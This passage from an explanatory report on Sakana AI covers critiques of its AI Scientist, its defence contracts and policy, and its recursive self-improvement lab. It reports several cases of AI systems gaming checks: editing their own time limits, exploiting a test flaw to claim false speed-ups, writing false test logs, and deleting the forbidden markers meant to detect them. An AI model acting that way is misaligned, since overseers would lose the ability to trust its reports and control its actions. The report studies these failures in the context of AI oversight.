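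Novelty is more doubtful. In Beel and colleagues' test, the system classed all 12 ideas as new, including well-known techniques such as processing training data in very small batches. It judged novelty by searching for keywords and examining at most ten results per query. One of its papers used the term "e-fold cross-validation" without citing the existing papers on the method, although Semantic Scholar listed them.

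For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to check 50 AI-written research documents, including ten papers that Sakana AI had showcased in 2024, for copied ideas by searching for earlier work with the same method. The experts gave a 5 when the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 when much of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose work seemed to have been copied, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24 percent. The share rises to 36 percent if the cases where nobody could be reached are included.

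Three of the ten AI Scientist papers were among the confirmed cases, two with a score of 5. This is strong evidence that the system's novelty check missed close matches, but weaker evidence that AI copies more than people do, because the experts did not examine any human-written papers in the same way.

The most serious problem was incorrect results. Four of the seven papers in Beel and colleagues' test contained wrong or invented numbers. One presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success for energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up and nobody had checked whether the one-second difference was meaningful. The system's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but missed the worst faults. Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which human reviewers had accepted. It accepted only one, which human reviewers had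 rejected.

Beel and colleagues acknowledge that their test covered only one topic, one template and one small dataset. They also used GPT-4o, although Lu and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better papers. The failure rates therefore apply to a fairly weak set-up of the 2024 version. The types of error are harder to dismiss, because the developers had already reported most of them. Lu and colleagues wrote that the system sometimes implemented ideas wrongly and that an early version had invented an entire table of results. They advised readers to treat its papers as hints of promising ideas and not to take the science at face value.

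The value of the results is partly a matter of taste, but the developers and their critics give fairly similar assessments. Lu and colleagues called the papers "medium-quality" but thought some findings deserved further study, such as one about how a small network's initial weights affect how soon it begins to generalise. Beel and colleagues likened the output to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but found the speed and price remarkable. Clune told Scientific American that the 2025 papers were "okay but not great", with some creative ideas but weak execution. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, saw no real novelty in the approach itself. In UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune places the value mainly in the future, when communities of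 AI agents might build on their own discoveries.

Cheap papers of this quality also burden the people who have to read them. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, expects AI-written papers to put much more pressure on peer review, and says the main conference does not allow papers written purely by AI. Clune agrees that there will be a lot of "slop and garbage" at first. Sakana AI watermarks the system's papers and recommends that others do the same.

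These findings are about systems built on models from 2024 and early 2025. The same pipeline may well do better with later models, as it did in the team's own comparison for the Nature paper.

### Three cases of gaming the test

Sakana AI's research systems have found shortcuts much like that of Ha's simulated giant, which fell over towards its goal. Such shortcuts are harder to notice in thousands of lines of code.

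The mildest case involved a limit rather than a score. Lu and colleagues had set a maximum time for each of The AI Scientist's experiments. When an experiment ran over, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept restarting itself until someone had to step in. Lu and colleagues disclosed all this in their 2024 paper, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case and reproduces the edits.

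*AI Finds A Way* describes the system as running in a controlled sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent a program from affecting anything outside it. The original paper, however, describes the sandboxing as minimal. Lu and colleagues recommended that anyone running the system isolate it strictly, restrict its internet access and cap its storage. A time limit is also weak protection if the program can change the limit.

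The AI CUDA Engineer caused more embarrassment. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced that this system could make AI calculations run 10 to 100 times faster than in PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. It used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that carry out individual calculations on NVIDIA's chips. A test program checked each kernel's answer and measured its running time. The search favoured kernels with the shortest measured times, including any that achieved them without doing the full calculation.

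A Twitter user examined the published kernels and found that the "AI CUDA Engineer" had exploited a flaw in how the test handled memory, according to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In a number of cases, this let the system escape the check for correctness. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, a news article later updated with the company's response, quotes Sakana AI's admission that the system had found other loopholes. The company apologised, strengthened the test and promised to revise its paper and results.

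In September 2025, a follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduced a stricter test and gave examples of kernels that had passed the old one with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Sakana AI's original archive of about 30,000 kernels remains useful to other researchers, but they have to filter it. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), an outside team compared its own kernels with Sakana AI's on 59 problems. For each problem, the team started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel in the archive and moved on to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch.

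The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies evolutionary search to a program that rewrites itself. It is an early example of recursive self-improvement, for which the company now has a laboratory. The name comes from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Sakana AI and Clune's laboratory replaced them with tests.

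The system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands. In each round it selects an agent from an archive, and that agent modifies its own code, perhaps by adding a better editing tool. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work join the archive, including some that score below their parents, because a weak version may contain an idea that proves useful several generations later.

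The score on SWE-bench, a test made from software faults that programmers had reported, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) reports smaller gains when the team switched off either the self-modification or the archive. Agents that had been improved using one language model also did better when the team gave them a different one, so the changes were not useful only for a single model. However, the language model itself stayed the same, and according to the paper, the agents could not change the procedure for selecting parents and maintaining the archive.

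The developers found the shortcuts in this case themselves. An agent was supposed to run tests on its code, but sometimes it only wrote a log falsely showing that they had run and passed. It later read the log and treated its changes as sound. The team then created a score for honest use of tools and asked the system to improve it. Many of the resulting versions addressed the problem. Others got a better score, in one case a perfect one, by deleting the markers the team used to detect false logs, although the team had explicitly forbidden this.

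The team noticed because the system records every change and the version it came from. The team had also run the experiments in a sandbox, under human supervision and with strict limits on web access. Lu and colleagues had recommended these kinds of precautions a year earlier. Sakana AI said the deleted markers were easy to detect, but that preventing such attempts would need more research.

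## Work for the Japanese state and the founders' statements on AI risk

At a news conference in Tokyo on 13 May 2025, Ha argued that Japan should be able to make its own AI for defence and cybersecurity. American foreign policy was turning inward, and he thought AI services could become "a bargaining chip for countries", The Japan Times reported. In September, he told AFP in Tokyo that people in many countries were debating whether to use Chinese or American models, and that a provider "might turn off their models". The American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in 2026 showed that a government can also cut off access.

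Ha wants Japan to have what is usually called sovereign AI, the ability to build, adapt and run the AI a country depends on without another country's permission. Sakana AI works on all three parts he named at the October symposium (pre-training, post-training and orchestration), but they offer very different amounts of independence.

### How much independence each part gives

Orchestration gives the least protection against losing access to models. Ha told AFP that a system combining several models could "continue to operate" after losing one, with slightly lower performance at first. That is plausible if only one supplier is lost, but combining models helps much less when one government controls several suppliers, as Fugu's reliance on American models showed.

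Sakana AI describes Namazu as open-weight models that it has post-trained for Japanese language, culture and business. Moonshot AI could not switch off the version built on its Kimi model, because Sakana AI can keep its copy of the weights. But if Moonshot stopped publishing new models, Namazu would need another base or fall behind. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training on data that its original developer chose. Sakana AI can change how Namazu answers questions about Japan, but it can't search the original data for gaps or deliberately planted faults, which a defence ministry has more reason to worry about than a start-up does.

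A developer controls the data and methods from the start only if it pre-trains the model itself. Takuya Akiba, the company's chief scientist and first author of the model-merging paper, announced Sakana's own series of models at the symposium under the provisional name Sawara. According to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026), the company intends to begin pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and to publish its weights in spring 2027 if the work stays on schedule. A larger model is to follow.

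Ha told CNBC that the company changed course because training a model from scratch was becoming feasible, according to *Sakana AI CEO 称基础模型为贬值最快资产* (杨, 2026). The small version is meant for customers who want to run a model on their own machines, which would suit organisations that cannot send confidential data to an outside service.

Sawara would still leave Japan dependent on foreign chips, and a small model is unlikely to match the strongest American ones. Ha's plan accounts for this performance gap, because the orchestration he described at the symposium combines Sakana AI's own models with the world's frontier models. His remark that foundation models lose their value unusually fast also applies to Sawara, so a country that wants its own competitive model has to keep paying for new ones.

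Other Japanese companies started pre-training before Sakana AI. Sacra's *Sakana Evolutionary Model Merge Advantage* describes SoftBank's plans for its Sarashina models, which range from 390 billion to a trillion parameters, and the supercomputer SoftBank has built to train them. Preferred Networks trained its PLaMo models from scratch and sells versions for finance and translation. Sakana AI avoided much of that expense by merging models. With Sawara, it takes on some of that expense and enters a field where it has less experience than its domestic rivals.

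### Government and defence work

The company's ties to the state began with civilian research. The economy ministry's Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC) helps Japanese developers obtain computing power. MLex's *Japan's Sakana AI, Sumitomo, SCSK team up to expand AI use* (2026) lists Sakana AI among the companies GENIAC has supported.

Sakana AI entered the defence field through a competition. In early 2025 the US Defense Innovation Unit and ATLA, the Japanese defence ministry's agency for acquisition and technology, asked companies for ideas on detecting biological threats and countering disinformation. Sixty companies took part and had a month to prepare. The final was held in Tokyo on 19 March, and Sakana AI was the only company to reach it in both categories. It won neither category but received the Innovative Spirit Award, one of three prizes given.

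For biological threats, the company proposed simulating how people move around Tokyo, to predict where an infection would spread, compare countermeasures and help trace an outbreak to its origin. Its other entry was a detector for AI-generated images and videos that also explains its results. The company built it on existing foundation models so it could quickly update the detector as image generators improved.

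The plans had become more military by 11 November 2025, when Motoki Sato presented the company's defence work at an ATLA symposium. Sato's slides describe two lines of work, autonomous control of uncrewed vehicles and analysis of public information for intelligence.

Developers usually have to program or train a drone's control system separately for each task and type of machine. Sakana AI wants a foundation model that can control many kinds of drone. A user describes the mission in ordinary language, and the model responds to the drone's camera images with commands such as moving forward or taking a picture. To photograph a forest fire, for example, the model has to recognise the fire, then direct the drone to fly closer and use its camera. In the company's indoor demonstration, the instruction was to find a tank, get as close as possible to observe it, look for others and land.

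A drone may lose its radio link, so its model has to be small enough to run on board. Sakana AI trains small models with a method called TAID, in which the small model gradually learns to imitate a large one. The company used it to make TinySwallow, a Japanese model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The intelligence system is based on the structure of The AI Scientist. The system chooses what to investigate, searches social media, scores what it finds, and writes and revises a report. It can group posts that tell a similar story, show how far each story has spread and raise an alert when one suddenly starts spreading quickly. In one example, it sorted posts about disaster relief into stories such as praise for rescuers, complaints of delay and the claim that someone was deliberately withholding supplies from certain areas. In another, it traced a photograph of an alligator supposedly seen in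 Tokyo to a road in North Carolina.

The first research contract came in March 2026 from ATLA's Defense Innovation Science and Technology Institute, which the agency founded in October 2024 to bring new technology into the armed forces. Corey Lee Bell of Australian Defence Magazine reported that the project is meant to combine images, sound and other data from land, sea and air, and to speed up decisions such as how to allocate resources. It also includes a small model that processes both images and text, for use on drones and portable control terminals.

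The contract belongs to a programme that adapts advanced civilian technology for early use by military units, according to ATLA's *実証型ブレークスルー研究の進捗について* (2025). The work goes beyond basic research but is still a trial. Fujitsu, a competitor, has a two-year contract from the same agency for a system of several AI agents meant to help commanders decide faster with fewer staff.

In August, SamSearch's *Japan Defense Ministry Awards Sakana AI Contract for Intelligence Analysis Pilot* (2026) reported a further contract, for AI agents that analyse intelligence. SamSearch dates the award to 23 August, but that was a Sunday, so it may be the date of the report instead. The project fits what Sato had presented nine months earlier, although SamSearch is a trade website and therefore weak evidence for the details of a defence contract.

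The largest opportunity is the command and control system of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF), Japan's military, which commanders use to receive information and give orders. Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Use of Domestic AI in SDF Command System* (2026) reported on 10 August that the government was considering using AI in this system for the first time. A Japanese model would form the core, to preserve the country's autonomy, and would connect to advanced American AI so that the two militaries could work together. The government's idea of sovereignty is therefore much like Ha's, combining a domestic core with continued use of foreign models.

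On 27 November Sakana AI set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense K.K., to compete for such orders and for work on drones. A separate company makes it easier to keep highly classified information away from the rest of the business. Ito is the subsidiary's chairman and chief executive, and Sato is its chief operating officer. When Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit* (2026) reported the subsidiary's creation on 30 November, the ministry had not announced a choice among the several candidates for the command system, which included Sakana AI's model.

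### The defence policy

Sakana AI's defence policy rules out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement. The company took these two prohibitions from a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, in which Anthropic did not want its contracts to cover either use. The prohibitions apply to Sakana AI and all its present and future subsidiaries, including Sakana Defense. The company also promises to use technical design and contract terms to prevent its products from being used to apply lethal force autonomously.

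For other military uses, the company relies on Japanese law. Article 9 of the constitution renounces war, and under the principle of *senshu bōei*, an exclusively defensive policy, the SDF may use only the minimum force needed for self-defence. Sakana AI says security legislation passed in 2015 wrote this principle into law. Separate rules control where Japanese companies may export defence technology and for what purpose. The company concludes that it should trust the existing framework and need not "reinvent the wheel".

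A good democratic argument for this position is that elected lawmakers have a better claim than a start-up's executives to decide what a country's armed forces may do. A supplier that kept a veto could also become the kind of unreliable provider Ha warns about. But a company that relies on the law also accepts any future changes to it.

The 2015 legislation, for example, put into effect a 2014 cabinet decision that Japan could, under strict conditions, use force to defend a close partner under attack. Earlier governments had held that Article 9 forbade this, and the article's text did not change. The export principles replaced a near-total ban in 2014. The government has since loosened them without needing a new law, in 2023 to send Japanese-made Patriot missiles to the United States and in 2024 so that a fighter aircraft it is developing with Britain and Italy could be sold to other countries.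 Further changes may be close. Jiji Press reported in August that the government planned to update its three main security documents by the end of 2026.

As evidence that legal restraint works in practice, Sakana AI cites the SDF's record of protecting the equipment of American and other partner forces every year since 2017 without using weapons to harm anyone. This does show some restraint, but the law excludes places where fighting is under way from that mission, so the record is little evidence of what would happen in a war and no evidence about AI.

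Limits on when a country may fight also do not rule out weapons that choose their own targets, since a purely defensive war could involve them. The company's own prohibition is therefore the relevant limit, but its wording allows a system that finds and ranks targets for an officer to approve, because a human is still involved even if the officer has only seconds to decide. The American system Maven, which Jiji Press cites as a model of what other countries are adopting, has reportedly cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from several hours to a few minutes. Sakana AI could help build something similar for Japan without breaking its policy.

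The drone in the tank demonstration chooses its own movements but only observes, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But the same ability to find and approach a vehicle would be useful in one. Whether the company could prevent that use depends on the technical and contractual measures it promises, which its policy does not describe.

The policy also does not define surveillance, so it is unclear what its prohibition covers. Following stories across social media is different from keeping files on individual citizens, and a government has legitimate reasons to look for foreign disinformation. But a tool that sorts complaints about disaster relief by theme and reach could also help officials monitor domestic criticism. Sakana AI discusses legal limits on force and exports, which do not address this use. It says these are only examples of Japan's many rules, but privacy law would have been a more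 relevant example.

### Misuse and loss of control

Ha's warnings about bargaining chips and withdrawn models concern dependence on foreign AI. Even a country without that dependence would face the risk that people use AI to do harm and the risk that AI systems escape the control of the people who run them. Sakana AI has addressed both risks in company statements.

On 20 November 2026, Sakana AI announced a Security Research Group to study cyber defence and the safety of AI itself. The group is separate from the commercial business and is supposed to publish its research, tests and guidelines for public benefit. Sakana AI (2026) cites figures from NIST, the US standards agency, showing that reports of software flaws rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. The company says people widely suspect that AI contributed to the rise, but that this needs more confirmation. It states as fact that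 attackers already use AI agents to break into many targets at once.

Besides faster repairs, the company wants to concentrate on design and treat security as part of a product's basic quality, in the tradition of Japanese manufacturing. Many attacks exploit familiar mistakes that developers keep making, such as failing to check what a user types into a program. If AI finds such flaws faster while companies go on producing them, the repair work will keep growing. The company argues that focusing on design would suit Japan, where many organisations leave maintenance to outside firms, run old systems and have few specialists to spare.

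The group also wants defensive agents in different organisations to share what they observe, so that an attack on one organisation would help protect the others. It has not yet worked out what the agents may share or whose consent they would need. It is also asking how to check an automatic repair against criteria that the AI making the repair cannot rewrite. This question matters to the company because its own systems have extended a time limit and deleted the markers meant to expose false test logs.

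Those incidents matter even more for the Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which the company founded in June 2026. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* sets out four stages. The company first builds models designed for agents, then uses them to run The AI Scientist. In the third, agents write, test and verify the code of the foundation models they run on. The fourth is "democratized AI", in which countries and institutions without enormous data centres can build their own advanced systems.

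The company's case that this can work with modest computing rests on its earlier projects. ShinkaEvolve, a program that evolves other programs, solved difficult optimisation problems after trying only 150 candidates. ALE-Agent came first in a programming contest with 804 human participants. These results are impressive, but even a small number of attempts can require a lot of computing, because each may use a large model that someone else paid to train. The announcement is also inconsistent about why ALE-Agent won. In it, the company attributes the victory partly to "massive inference-time scaling", which means running a model a great deal while it works on a problem, but later says the agent did not win "by burning more inference".

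Sakana AI openly acknowledges that evolutionary searches have drifted away from the conditions they were meant for, self-modifications have passed tests but failed in real use, and agents have found ways around their constraints. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement, and promises to publish negative results and to build verifiable safeguards into its systems from the start. It has published negative results before, for instance when it described the Darwin Gödel Machine's false logs. The promise of safeguards is harder to judge because the announcement includes no design for them and no condition under which the laboratory would stop an experiment.

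Reporters compared the announcement with recent warnings from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race* found that Sakana AI focused on the benefits. Anthropic also expected benefits, but feared that self-improving systems could develop faster than institutions could respond, and had suggested that a global pause in frontier development was worth considering. Riethmüller drew the same contrast in *AIs that program themselves*, written for the German technology site Heise, but noted that Sakana AI had also identified risks.

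Sakana AI's list concerns systems that do their task badly or dishonestly, which engineers can hope to catch with better tests, while Anthropic is concerned that people might lose control even of systems that are very good at improving themselves. The first problem can lead to the second, because a system that behaves deceptively in tests is hard to supervise. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not alter the procedure that selected them. If agents verify the code of their own foundation models, as proposed for the third stage, people will need some check that the agents cannot alter.

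The fourth stage makes a slowdown harder. A pause now would mainly require agreement among the few companies and governments with the largest data centres. If recursive self-improvement worked on the modest budgets Sakana AI hopes for, many more organisations could attempt it, and an agreement would have to cover them too. The company presents that wide access as a public good. The Decoder points out that nobody has yet shown that self-improving systems can make up for the advantage of large data centres.
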